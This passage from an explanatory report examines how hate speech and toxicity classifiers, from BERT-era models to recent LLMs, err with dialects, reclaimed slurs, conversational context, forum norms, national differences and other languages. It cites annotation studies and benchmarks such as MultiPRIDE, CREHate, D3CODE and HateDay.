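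The workers may have changed their minds because they understood the tweets better, or because they didn't want to seem prejudiced. About three-quarters of them were white. The experiment shows that information about the speaker changes people's labels, but it doesn't show which labels are right. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes later work by Sap's team in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. Unfamiliarity with a dialect therefore doesn't explain all of the bias in labels.

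Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same problem in classifiers trained on each of five sets of tweets. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, also found it in toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier. Toxic-bert scored text in African American English as 1.8 times as toxic on average as text in Standard American English. For "identity hate" the ratio was 8.8. Toxic-bert is much smaller and simpler than current LLMs, so we can't infer from this result how they treat the dialect.

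### Friendly insults and reclaimed slurs

Groups can also have their own customs about rudeness. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, draw on research into "mock impoliteness", in which LGBTQ people insult one another playfully, partly to cope with hostility from outsiders. They found that Perspective rated tweets from drag queens on the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race* as more toxic than tweets from white nationalists.

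This comparison makes sense because white nationalists can be polite. The "With respect" post about Minister Varo's ethnic background would probably get a lower score for rudeness than a drag queen's tweet calling her best friend a bitch. Perspective did measure rudeness, but a platform that used its score to find hatred would have removed the wrong tweets.

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested the effect of the speaker more directly. They chose 109 tweets in which a slur seemed not to be derogatory, all by users who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, and replaced the slur with each of eight slurs in turn. Six transgender or non-binary annotators then judged whether each text would be harmful if a member of the group named by the slur had written it, and if an outsider had.

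Annotators judged 15.5% of the texts harmful when the imagined speaker was a member and 82.4% harmful when the speaker was an outsider. The words were identical, so the whole difference came from the imagined speaker. But part of that difference was built into the definition of harm. Nine of its eleven criteria, including using a slur pejoratively and stereotyping a minority, applied only to outsiders, so annotators who followed the instructions had to judge members more leniently.

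The models of the time did badly when compared with annotators' judgements that assumed a member of the group had written the texts. GPT-3.5 found 97% of the harmful texts, but only 18% of the texts it flagged were harmful, compared with about 16% if it had flagged every text. Telling the model that a member of the group had written the text helped a little. Adding four worked examples with explanations helped more, but still only 31% of its flags were right. With the same information and examples, the share of correct flags from LLaMA 2, an open model, rose from 19% to 40%.

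The models also made poor use of clues in the text. One tweet used the slur to say that not all members of the group work in computing and that "some of us are actually really dumb". The word "us" shows that the writer claims to belong to the group. On texts with clues like this, about 95% of GPT-3.5's flags were wrong when it got no extra help, and about 90% were wrong when it got both the writer's identity and the examples.

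### Reclaimed slurs in 2026

A newer test suggests that reclaimed use is still difficult for classifiers to detect. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 19 teams built classifiers to find reclaimed LGBTQ terms in posts from Twitter and Reddit. Five native speakers labelled each post by majority vote.

| Language | Posts | Reclaimed | Annotators' agreement (alpha) | Best average F1, text only |
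|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1,811 | 346 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 1,461 | 221 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| English | 1,711 | 147 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

Labelling every post "not reclaimed" would have scored between about 0.45 and 0.48, so all three winners had learned something. But the Italian score overstates how well the classifiers could recognise reclaimed use from context. In the Italian test posts, a respelled version of one slur ("forcio" and its variants) appeared 61 times and was always reclaimed. "Trans", usually a neutral word, appeared 456 times and was reclaimed only five times. A classifier could get most of these posts right from the word alone.

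The English labels are a weaker standard, because annotators agreed only slightly more than chance. One English post is labeled "reclaimed" although its writer says they use a slur for transgender people only when working on cars. Kurrek and colleagues would probably have put it in the same category as their examples about car transmissions. A model that disagreed with this label might well be right, so the winning system's F1 of 0.64 may reflect flaws in the labels as much as flaws in the system. That system was based on Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small commercial LLM. Most teams used older kinds of text model, and the competition did not test the strongest LLMs of late 2026.

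In a second round for Italian and Spanish, teams could also use the biographies from authors' profiles. The organisers expected this to help, since reclaimed use depends so much on the speaker. But more than half the entries that competed in both rounds got worse, and none improved by much more than 0.03. The best Spanish score was 0.74 with biographies and 0.78 without. Some teams blamed biographies like "Music lover" or "Madrid", which give no hint of whether someone is gay.

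### Should a classifier know who is speaking?

An uninformative biography is a poor test of whether identity matters. A platform could instead give its classifier the information Dorn's annotators used by asking users for their ethnicity, sexuality and gender identity, but there are good reasons not to.

The first concern is privacy. People have lost jobs and families when others learned that they were gay or transgender, and in some countries they can go to prison. A platform with a record of its users' sexuality could leak it or have to hand it to a government. *The Impact of Generative Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on AI and LGBTQ people, lists misuse of such data among the worries this group is likely to have.

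Guessing a speaker's identity doesn't avoid the problem. One MultiPRIDE team, AIWizards, trained a model to estimate from people's tweets and biographies how likely they were to belong to the LGBTQ community. The team's entries ranked in the middle for Italian and lower for Spanish. If a platform did the same, it could remove someone's harmless post because of a wrong guess. Even a correct guess would create a record of the person's identity that they never agreed to. Dialect is also an unreliable guide to race, for the same reasons that African American English is an imperfect proxy for it in research.

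People can also lie about who they are. If the platform let self-described lesbians use "dyke" freely, the man who wanted the march banned could add "proud lesbian" to his profile. Checking such claims would require more evidence about people's private lives, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would be acceptable. Those most willing to lie might well be those who most wanted to abuse others, and some honest users would refuse to answer.

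Knowing whether a writer belongs to the group a slur targets doesn't settle what the writer intended. Members of a group can use a slur to demean one another. Dorn's annotators judged some texts harmful even coming from members, although the definition of harm exempted members from most of its criteria. They did so more often when the writer applied the slur to someone else. Outsiders can also repeat a slur to report or condemn it, and the annotators were less likely to judge those uses harmful.

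It is also unclear who counts as a member. Of the four annotators who described themselves, all identified with the word "queer", but only two with "dyke", two with "fag" and one with a slur for transgender people. A gay man may have no more right to that last word than a straight man, and a transgender woman may hate hearing it from anyone. A single "LGBTQ" label on a profile would not capture these differences.

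## How much do the surrounding conversation and a forum's own norms change the judgement?

The messages before a post are already on the platform, so a moderator can read them without prying into anyone's private life, as finding out a speaker's sexuality might require. These messages can change what a post means. Suppose somebody writes "Good. Varo next." in reply to news that another minister has resigned over false rent figures. The writer wants Varo to resign too, which is an ordinary political opinion. If the news is instead that a gunman has killed the other minister, the writer is hoping that someone will murder Varo.

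The reply contains no insult or swear word, and it has the same target both times. A classifier that sees only those three words has to give the same answer in both conversations, so it will be wrong in one of them. Several teams have measured how common such cases are by having people label the same posts with and without the preceding messages.

### The same posts with and without context

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) asked two groups of crowd workers to judge whether comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, were toxic. A toxic comment was one rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion. One group saw each comment alone, while the other also saw the discussion's title and the previous comment. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos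 and colleagues (2021) ran a larger version of the experiment with comments from news sites.

In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) asked people whether tweets were abusive. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) had people sort Reddit comments into hate, counter-hate (opposing somebody else's hate) and neutral.

| Platform | Posts | Context shown | What changed with context |
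|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 250 random comments | Parent and title | 13 labels (5%): 9 became toxic and 4 became harmless |
| News sites | 10,000 random comments | Parent | About 5% of labels; toxicity scores fell more often than they rose |
| Twitter | 8,018 tweets with earlier messages still online | All the earlier tweets still available | Abusive tweets fell from 1,472 (18%) to 800 (10%) |
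| Reddit | 6,846 comments from exchanges containing hate words | Parent | 38% of labels; many neutral comments became hate or counter-hate |

Context may matter more for toxic comments than the 5% change in labels suggests, because most comments are harmless with or without it. Annotators who saw the context labelled only 16 of the Wikipedia comments toxic, and those who didn't see it judged 9 of those 16 harmless. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that a classifier could perfectly match the judgements of people who read comments in isolation and still miss much of the toxicity.

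On Twitter, such a classifier would flag too much. At least 672 of the 1,472 tweets that looked abusive when read alone did not look abusive in context, so a classifier that flagged exactly those 1,472 would be wrong about at least 46% of them. The figure for Twitter as a whole may be lower. Menini and colleagues took their tweets from the Founta set, but could still retrieve only 55% of its harmless tweets and 39% of its abusive ones, partly because users had deleted tweets and Twitter had suspended accounts. The worst abuse, which would look abusive in any context, was probably the most likely to be missing.

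Context had opposite effects on the two platforms partly because people write differently on them. Wikipedia's editors are mostly polite, so few comments look abusive and turn out to be harmless in context, but context can show that a seemingly polite comment is a sneer. For example, "Great argument!" sounds like praise until one reads the comment it replies to, which calls someone "inherently stupid".

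The tweets contain a lot of swearing between people who seem to know each other. When someone jokes about giving up the word "bitch", one user replies "hell yeah bitches hate that shit". Menini and colleagues read this as banter between friends, though a woman who came across it might still reasonably object. The correlation between swearing and the label "abusive" (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.77 when annotators saw tweets alone and 0.39 when they saw the thread.

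The amount of context mattered too. When annotators saw the earlier messages, the number of tweets labelled abusive fell by 42% among those with one earlier message and by 56% among those with six or more. The Wikipedia researchers had tried showing longer threads, but crowd workers tended to ignore them, so the researchers showed only the parent comment and asked whether it was more or less toxic than the comment being labelled. This made people read the parent, but may also have made them look harder for toxicity.

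Yu and colleagues found many more changes partly because they selected heated exchanges, in which either the comment or its parent contained a word from a list of hate terms. Their counter-hate label also depends on context by definition, because counter-hate has to oppose something another person wrote. Of the comments that annotators labelled counter-hate when they saw the parent, annotators who saw only the comment had labelled 55% neutral and 19% hate. (The paper's discussion reverses the direction of these percentages, but only this reading fits its other figures.) One such comment suggests that a man may be an "a\*\*hole" if women treat him badly. The man had just called women stupid and hate-filled, so the reply is rude but opposes hate.

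In the news-site data, each comment's toxicity score was the share of annotators who found it toxic. With context, the score fell for 24% of comments and rose for 10%. This suggests that context usually excuses a comment, though group size could explain some of the imbalance, probably not all of it. About ten people rated each comment without context and only five rated it with context, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who objects. If context had no effect and every annotator had a 5% chance of objecting to any comment, the score would still be lower in the smaller group for about 31% of comments and higher for about 21%. Xenos and colleagues also describe the earlier Wikipedia experiment as finding less toxicity with context, when it found more.

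Annotators can also disagree about a post under the same conditions, so context did not cause every change in these experiments. This matters most for the Reddit figure of 38%, because two separate groups of people chose between three labels.

### Why did classifiers gain so little?

Early classifiers that read the context did hardly better than those that didn't, which is surprising if context changes the labels people give. The usual method is to join the parent and the reply into one text, with a marker between them, and train the classifier to predict the reply's label. To handle "Good. Varo next.", the classifier would have to learn that "next" refers to what happened to the other minister. It might learn only that a killing in the parent is a sign of an offensive reply, and then it would also flag "How awful, her poor children."

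Pavlopoulos and colleagues used 20,000 Wikipedia comments to test several ways of giving classifiers the parent comment. They measured how often a classifier scored a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one. BERT did so 73% to 76% of the time without the parent comment and 73% to 75% with it. Perspective improved from 79% to 82%, a difference that could be due to chance.

They suggested that too few comments depended on context for it to matter. If context changes 5% of labels, a classifier that used it perfectly could gain at most about five percentage points of accuracy, and one that corrected a third of the relevant errors would gain less than two. Xenos and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Giving Perspective the parent comment made no visible difference over all 10,000 news-site comments, but it reduced errors on those whose toxicity score had moved by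 at least 20 percentage points. They also trained a version of BERT to predict which comments depended on context, and it found clearly more of them than random sampling did. A platform could use such a tool to decide when a moderator needs to read the parent.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, however. On Reddit, where the parent comment changed more than a third of the labels, adding it raised RoBERTa's average F1 only from 0.58 to 0.61. When Yu and colleagues added more training data, including examples of people agreeing and disagreeing, the scores were 0.61 without the parent comment and 0.64 with it. Almost half of the errors that the parent comment corrected were on comments that lacked necessary information, and about a fifth involved sarcasm or irony.

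Another possible reason is that people had labelled most training data without context. Perspective learned from such labels, which don't reflect how a parent comment changes the way people judge a reply. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested this by training BERT on labels made with context, and found no benefit. But only 151 of the 10,000 comments they had labelled with context were toxic, which left about 90 for training and 30 for testing, so they could easily have missed a benefit. The Reddit result is more informative, because the researchers trained and tested on labels made with the parent comment, and the gain was still small.

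In the Twitter experiment, BERT had an average F1 of 0.89 when neither it nor the annotators saw the earlier tweets, and at most 0.77 when both did. The labels changed along with the input, and Menini and colleagues did not test how well BERT could predict the with-context labels from the tweet alone, so we can't tell from these scores whether the earlier tweets helped or hurt it. The with-context labels were harder to predict, though, probably because swearing was no longer such a reliable clue.

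In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026) trained four multilingual text models on 7,388 English and Danish replies. Annotators had recorded whether each reply was hateful, whether it was constructive, and whether it agreed with the message it answered. Including that earlier message in the input raised the best model's average F1 from 0.816 to 0.820, but lowered another model's by two points.

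Adding the parent message raised the best model's F1 on the agreement label only from 0.71 to 0.72, even though whether a reply agrees or disagrees depends on what it is replying to. The models could apparently guess agreement fairly well from words in the reply, such as "exactly" or "no", and learned little about comparing the two messages. Inconsistent labels may also have limited their performance, since the annotators agreed only moderately with each other (alpha 0.50 in English and 0.55 in Danish).

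### When context does help

Context helped a classifier detect hate speech in replies to news tweets. For *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), Pérez, Luque and colleagues collected 56,869 replies to tweets by Argentine newspapers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their annotators always saw the newspaper's tweet and the article. A Spanish version of BERT had an F1 of 0.655 on hate speech when given only the reply, and 0.697 when also given the newspaper's tweet.

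Many of these replies mean little without the news story they answer. "This is great, an example to others" is labelled hateful in the dataset because it responds to a report that neighbours had beaten to death a young man accused of stealing cars. The researchers counted hatred of criminals as hate speech, which many definitions would not. Context helped most in this category, raising F1 by 17 points, compared with 12 points for attacks on LGBTI people.

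Some of this improvement may come from the classifier using words in the headline without relating them to the reply. The word "transgender" in a headline, for example, indicates which group any hate is likely to concern. That would help the classifier name the group under attack, but it could also make the classifier more likely to label a supporter's reply to the same headline as hateful. Even with the headline, the classifier often missed insults such as deliberately calling a transgender woman a man.

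Giving the classifier still more text, the whole article as well as the tweet, lowered its F1 from 0.697 to 0.681. *ConvAbuse* (2021), which studied abuse of conversational AI systems, found that two older kinds of classifier got worse as they received more of the conversation, perhaps because the data contained too few examples of each pattern. Fakhraei (2024), in *Context-Aware Hate Speech Detection*, compared comments alone, comments with their parents, and whole threads. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Context helped to find more of some kinds of abuse, but models without it were right more often when they flagged something. A classifier that uses the thread may therefore catch more veiled abuse but also remove more harmless replies, perhaps because it flags a reply for the hostility around it.

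Researchers still disagree about how much conversational context can improve classifiers. *Context Matters* (2025) reports substantial gains in four classifiers from adding features of the parent tweet. In *Graphically Speaking*, Nouri, Cointet and Clavel attribute the mixed results to oversimplified representations of conversations. They instead represent a thread as a network, which preserves who replied to what. This seems sensible for a long argument, where the message posted just before a reply may belong to a different exchange.

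### Language models, images and video

The classifiers in these experiments are small models that researchers trained for the task. A current LLM can process a long thread without special training, and would probably interpret "next" correctly in the reply about Varo. But newer models do not necessarily classify replies more accurately. Dencker and colleagues consider it unsettled whether LLMs or small trained classifiers do better. On their data, Jev, a 2026 model built for fast text classification, did substantially worse than their own models, particularly in Danish.

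Context can also be a picture. "Time to take out the rubbish" is harmless above a photograph of bins and hateful above one of a refugee family. *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes memes in which neither the image nor the words are hateful alone, so a program that checks them separately will flag neither.

Models that read images and text together can still miss how the two relate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that they tended to ignore context and irony in memes, reacted too strongly to particular words, and missed coded hate. They also sometimes chose the right label for a bad reason, so a moderator who saw only the label would not know that the model might fail on other memes.

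In a video, the relevant context may be a minute earlier. *CLARA* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the hate emerges over several clips, and no single frame or remark fully reveals it. A platform that samples a few frames to save money could miss such a video, however good its model.

### What each forum allows

A moderator who has read a whole thread may still need to know which forum it was posted on. Some forums exist so that people can post photographs of themselves and invite insults. "You look like a boiled potato" is the kind of reply people ask for there, but it would be cruel in a support group for people with eating disorders.

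Reddit is useful for studying these differences because it has thousands of forums, called subreddits, each with its own rules enforced by volunteer moderators. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) looked for rules that most subreddits share. The researchers used more than 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 subreddits, and a classifier for each subreddit that predicted what its moderators would remove. They examined the comments that at least 85 of the 100 classifiers would have removed.

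They found eight widely shared norms. Most concern abuse or unwanted material, such as racist and homophobic hate speech, misogynistic slurs, personal attacks and pornographic links. But one covers criticism of moderators as well as abuse of them, and another covers opposing views about Donald Trump. What counts as "opposing" depends on the subreddit, so one forum could remove a comment for an opinion of Trump that is normal in another.

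Neither criticising a moderator nor disagreeing about Trump is abuse. Moderators of a fan forum may have good reasons to remove such comments, such as keeping every thread from turning into the same quarrel, and the writer can usually post elsewhere. But if someone uses removed comments as examples of abuse, a classifier trained on them would learn to treat dissent as abuse, and a platform that applied it everywhere would ban dissent even in forums that allow it.

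Researchers can avoid part of this problem by studying only norms that nearly all forums share. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) does this for 97 popular subreddits. It leaves out comments that break only local rules, which makes its count easier to compare across forums, but the count doesn't measure how often people break the rules of the forum they are in. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021) provides a dataset that includes both the conversation and the type of rule broken, so a classifier can learn that a comment broke a particular forum's rules.

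An LLM's prompt can include the forum's rules. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement between Reddit moderators, asked models including GPT-5 Mini whether to approve or remove a comment, given its text and the subreddit's name, description and rules. The wording of the prompt mattered less for larger models. The inputs did not include earlier messages, so a model might have a forum's rule against personal attacks but lack the messages showing that a comment was a joke between friends.

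Written rules also leave a lot out. "Be respectful" may forbid swearing in one forum and permit everything short of a slur in another, and regular members learn the difference by watching what moderators remove. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found that LLMs reached only moderate accuracy and had trouble with rules specific to one community, though they did better on incivility and hate speech.

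Showing a model moderators' earlier decisions can supply some of this knowledge. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tested Jev on PluRule, a set of Reddit discussions where a model must decide whether a comment breaks a rule and, if so, which one. In six large communities, including forums about Israel and Palestine, Excel and Pokémon trading, seeing past decisions raised its score by 12 points, compared with 5 points on a broader PluRule test. Smaller forums may have fewer useful decisions to learn from, and a model will also learn any unfairness in how moderators enforced the rules.

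Even a model that perfectly predicted the decisions of a forum's moderators would not settle whether a post was abuse. People who join a forum for trading insults have accepted being insulted there, so its norms are a good reason to leave their insults up. If members also call immigrants parasites there, that norm may be just as well established, but the immigrants never agreed to it.

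## Do people and classifiers judge the same post differently across countries?

A global platform lacks the shared way of talking that members of a forum soon learn, and a moderator in Manila may have to judge a quarrel between two people in Lagos. If the moderator would label a post differently from most Nigerians, there are three likely reasons. The moderator may not know the language well enough to understand the words. They may understand every word but lack local knowledge, such as which ethnic group a nickname refers to. Or they may understand the post fully but find it less offensive than Nigerians do because the two countries have different norms.

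A platform can fix a lack of language skill or local knowledge by hiring other moderators or improving its software. But if norms differ between countries, it has to choose whose to follow. Most studies record that labels differ but not why.

### Five countries that share a language

In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same 1,580 posts as hate or non-hate. Their dataset, CREHate, combines 980 posts from an older, mostly American dataset with 150 posts from each of the other four countries. Five annotators in each country labelled every post, and the majority decided the country's label.

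All five countries agreed on 56% of the posts. One country differed from the rest on another 26%, and the countries split three to two on the remaining 18%. Australia and Britain agreed most often (84% of posts), and Singapore and South Africa least often (74%).

But any two groups of five people will disagree about some posts. To measure this, the researchers repeatedly drew two random groups from the 25 people who had labelled each post, ignoring nationality. These groups disagreed on about 19% of posts, while pairs of countries disagreed on 21% on average, so nationality added only about two percentage points. Singapore and South Africa disagreed more, on 26% of posts, though recruitment may explain some of that gap because the researchers used a different crowdsourcing company in Singapore. People within a country often disagreed too. Their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.34 in Singapore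 to 0.46 in the United States.

Annotators need local knowledge to judge some of the posts that divided countries. One contained a slur for Aboriginal Australians. Annotators in Australia, Britain and South Africa labelled it hateful, but those in Singapore and the United States did not, probably because many didn't know the word.

Another post called the "holier than thou" attitude of Malays "kinda sickening". Australian and British annotators labelled it hateful, while the Singaporeans, who know much more about Malays, did not. They may have read it as an everyday complaint about pious neighbours. But most Singaporeans are ethnically Chinese, and the researchers did not compare labels by ethnicity. Malay Singaporeans might well have labelled the post hateful too, so following the majority label in a country could mean ignoring the minority that a post attacks.

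Two of the researchers read 400 of the disputed posts and judged why annotators in different countries had disagreed. They most often blamed sarcasm, followed by annotators' opinions on divisive topics, swearing, and missing information. One post was sarcastic about the repeal of "377A", which means little to anyone who doesn't know that this was Singapore's law against sex between men. These explanations are guesses, because the researchers did not ask the annotators for their reasons.

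Lee and colleagues also tested five language models of the time. The best, GPT-4, matched the American labels on 81% of posts and the Singaporean labels on 75%, with the other three countries in between. It agreed with each country's labels about as often as the other countries did. The gap remained on posts where all five of a country's annotators agreed, with GPT-4 matching 95% of those labels for the United States and 87% for Singapore. Naming the country in the prompt did not help. Training data may be one cause, since *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) found that English hate speech datasets represent English-speaking countries very unevenly.

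### Individuals differ more than countries

For *D3CODE* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues recruited a much wider group of 4,309 people from 21 countries across eight regions. Each person rated 40 English comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. Earlier raters had tended to disagree about half the comments, and many others mentioned religion, gender or sexuality, so people would probably agree more about ordinary posts.

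Regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned social groups. One comment complained about transgender athletes and students and blamed feminism. A majority of raters found it offensive in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania, but not in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Indian region or the region around China. This split doesn't follow any obvious line between liberal and conservative societies. With as few as three raters in a region, one person could have changed that region's result.

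Another comment called a man a hypocrite and a "child predator" and taunted Donald Trump's supporters for defending him. Most North American raters did not find it offensive, while most raters in Latin America and the Indian region did. North Americans may have been more likely to recognise the scandal behind it. If so, the disagreement reflected differences in what raters knew as much as in what they considered rude.

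In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) analysed the same people's ratings in more detail. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, compared with 0.80 in Oceania and in the region around China. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed by more than chance would explain. The differences were somewhat smaller, but still present, among the half of participants who had received a definition of extremely offensive language.

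This suggests that norms vary, because people were not just using the word "offensive" in different senses. But some may have misunderstood the comments. All the participants said they read English well, but those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania reported not understanding about 6% of comments, compared with 2% to 4% elsewhere. People in Egypt or Vietnam are unlikely to have understood these comments better than Americans did, so some of them probably guessed.

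Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, while country accounted for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018) reported a similar finding in an earlier study, *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*.

The 2.9% may understate the importance of country because it measures how strict a country's raters were overall. If one country objected mostly to blasphemy and another mostly to racism, they could have the same average rating and still disagree about hundreds of posts. A better test is whether people agree more with their own region than with others. Davani and colleagues found that they do, but only slightly. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.14 among North Americans and 0.11 between North Americans and everyone else. No region scored above 0.14.

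The participants also answered a questionnaire about their moral values. People who cared more than their compatriots about protecting others from harm gave higher ratings, by 0.14 for each point on a five-point scale. But grouping people by their moral values did not reliably produce agreement either. Agreement ranged from 0.07 to 0.18 across six such groups.

A platform therefore can't learn what Egyptians find offensive by hiring three Egyptian annotators, since another three might give quite different answers. It would need many Egyptian annotators for each post, which is expensive, and they would often disagree.

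### When a curse is only an exclamation

Researchers often train classifiers in one language and use them in another, which creates a further problem. Most labelled posts are in English, but multilingual models can process dozens of languages. A model trained to detect hate speech in English posts can therefore label Italian ones without any labelled Italian examples.

The Italian phrase "porca puttana" literally combines "pig" and "slut", but people shout it when something goes wrong. In one tweet, the writer used it while asking how anyone could break a washing machine. Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, found that a multilingual version of BERT trained only on other languages classified this tweet as hatred of women. It did the same to all 276 test tweets containing the phrase, though the annotators judged none of them misogynist.

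| Test tweets | Contain a taboo exclamation | Correct, trained on other languages | Correct, trained on the same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 294 | 3% | 99% |
| Spanish | 627 | 58% | 82% |

The Spanish word "puta" is harder to classify because it can be either an exclamation or an insult to a woman. English speakers also swear as an exclamation, but they don't use words for women in quite this way, so the model could not learn the difference from English training data.

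A model trained on English and Spanish had an average F1 of 0.44 at detecting misogyny in Italian tweets. Adding 1% of the Italian training tweets, about 25, raised this to 0.66, compared with 0.81 for a model trained on Italian alone. *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (2022) likewise recommends labelling some posts in the target language. For hate speech against immigrants, training on English and training on Spanish both gave an F1 of 0.63 on Spanish tweets.

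The Italian failure was almost entirely due to poor knowledge of the language. An English speaker could agree with Italians about what counts as misogyny and still misread "porca puttana". The Italian-trained model's 99% may overstate how well it understands the phrase, though. No misogynist test tweet contained it, so the model could have scored well by treating every tweet with the phrase as harmless, and it might miss a real attack on a woman that included it.

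### Which languages help one another?

Newer models still transfer unevenly between languages. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open LLM, on hate speech in each of 14 languages separately and tested each trained version on all 14, giving 196 combinations.

The models usually did best in the language they were trained on, with an average F1 of 0.96 in English and 0.91 in Arabic. The English-trained model scored 0.78 in French, 0.74 in Spanish and 0.69 in German. The Bengali-trained model scored only 0.42 in German, and the Chinese-trained one 0.38 in Arabic. About half the German and Arabic test posts were hateful, so random guessing would have scored about 0.50.

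The researchers compared these scores with three facts about each pair of languages, using a correlation that would be 1 or −1 for a perfect relationship:

- Similarity of the languages' structure: 0.46
- Overlap between the years when researchers collected the posts: 0.35
- Difference in the amount of hateful training data: −0.19

Similar languages and posts from the same period help, but they leave much unexplained. Indonesian and Persian are unrelated, yet the Indonesian-trained model scored 0.79 in Persian and beat the model trained on Persian itself. One reason may be that the Persian training set had only about 1,000 hateful posts, while the Indonesian one had 4,500. Bokaei and colleagues suggest that shared culture may also help, but this is only a hypothesis based on reading examples.

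The datasets also came from research teams that chose different topics and definitions, so a low score doesn't always mean that people express hatred differently in the two languages.

The models transferred best on crude abuse. The Spanish-trained model recognised Chinese posts that called feminists brainless bitches. It missed a post that disparaged women by saying the Yang family had ruined a Tang emperor's reputation. The post alludes to the emperor's consort Yang Guifei, whom tradition blames for a disastrous rebellion. Even a perfect translation would not include this background, so the error came from a lack of local knowledge. The Korean-trained model did better on such posts.

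Combining all the languages in one training set raised F1 by 5 points in Spanish and 2 in English but lowered it by 16 in both Persian and Malay, which had less data. When the researchers instead combined only languages that had transferred well to one another, scores rose by about 3 points on average and fell in no language. They chose these groups using the same test results, so the gain might be smaller on new data.

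### One day on Twitter

Most of these test sets contain far more hate speech than a user would normally see. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by sampling 240,000 tweets at random from everything posted on September 21, 2022. The sample has 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and another 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three annotators labelled each tweet hateful, offensive or neutral.

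On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were 2.5 times as common as hateful ones in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese.

The researchers measured models by average precision. Each model ranks tweets from most to least likely to be hateful. For each hateful tweet, average precision takes the share of tweets up to and including that one that are hateful, then averages those shares. If there are two hateful tweets and they rank first and fourth, the shares are 100% and 50%, so average precision is 75%. A random ranking of HateDay would score around 1%.

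| Tweets | Perspective, existing datasets | Perspective, HateDay | Llama 3.1 8B, HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 18.7% | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| English | 58.9% | 10.1% | 4.6% |
| French | 40.1% | 37.7% | 7.3% |
| German | 53.6% | 18.8% | 5.8% |
| Indonesian | 65.5% | 11.1% | 2.5% |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 14.5% | 2.2% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 34.1% | 7.2% |
| Turkish (not supported by Perspective) | 31.4% | 6.5% | 2.9% |
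| United States | 58.9% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| India | 61.9% | 42.9% | 13.4% |
| Nigeria | 44.1% | 8.6% | 2.6% |
| Kenya | 31.6% | 9.1% | 1.5% |

The same Llama model scored 88.5% on HateCheck's English sentences. With the best model for each language, the average was 23% for the five European languages and 9% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish.

Perspective may have scored much higher for India than for Kenya partly because hate speech was about eight times as common in the Indian tweets. Suppose a classifier worked equally well in both countries, catching half of all hateful tweets and wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Its flags would be right 46% of the time in India and 9% of the time in Kenya. The Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets, so the score for Kenya is very uncertain.

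Confusing offensive speech with hateful speech is much more damaging because hateful speech is rare. On average, about a third of the 50 tweets that the best model ranked highest in each language or country were offensive but not hateful. In Arabic, English and Portuguese, and in the United States and Kenya, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the very top of the ranking. Davidson's classifier made the same kind of mistake in 2017.

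Tonneau and colleagues counted attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", as hate speech, and these made up 66% of the hateful German tweets. Models missed political hate disproportionately often in ten of the twelve samples. Many definitions of hate speech don't cover political parties, so some of these misses may come from the definition a model learned.

Local training data helped in Nigeria, where a classifier developed for Nigerian tweets scored 30.9% and Perspective scored 8.6%. That classifier also had an advantage because its developers had used much the same definition as HateDay. Local training data was evidently not enough in India, where Perspective scored 42.9% and the best open classifier developed for that country scored 7.8%.

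Moderators using the best of these models would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English, to catch more than 80% of the hate speech. The LLMs tested were small models from 2024, and current ones would probably do much better.

### Singapore's three languages

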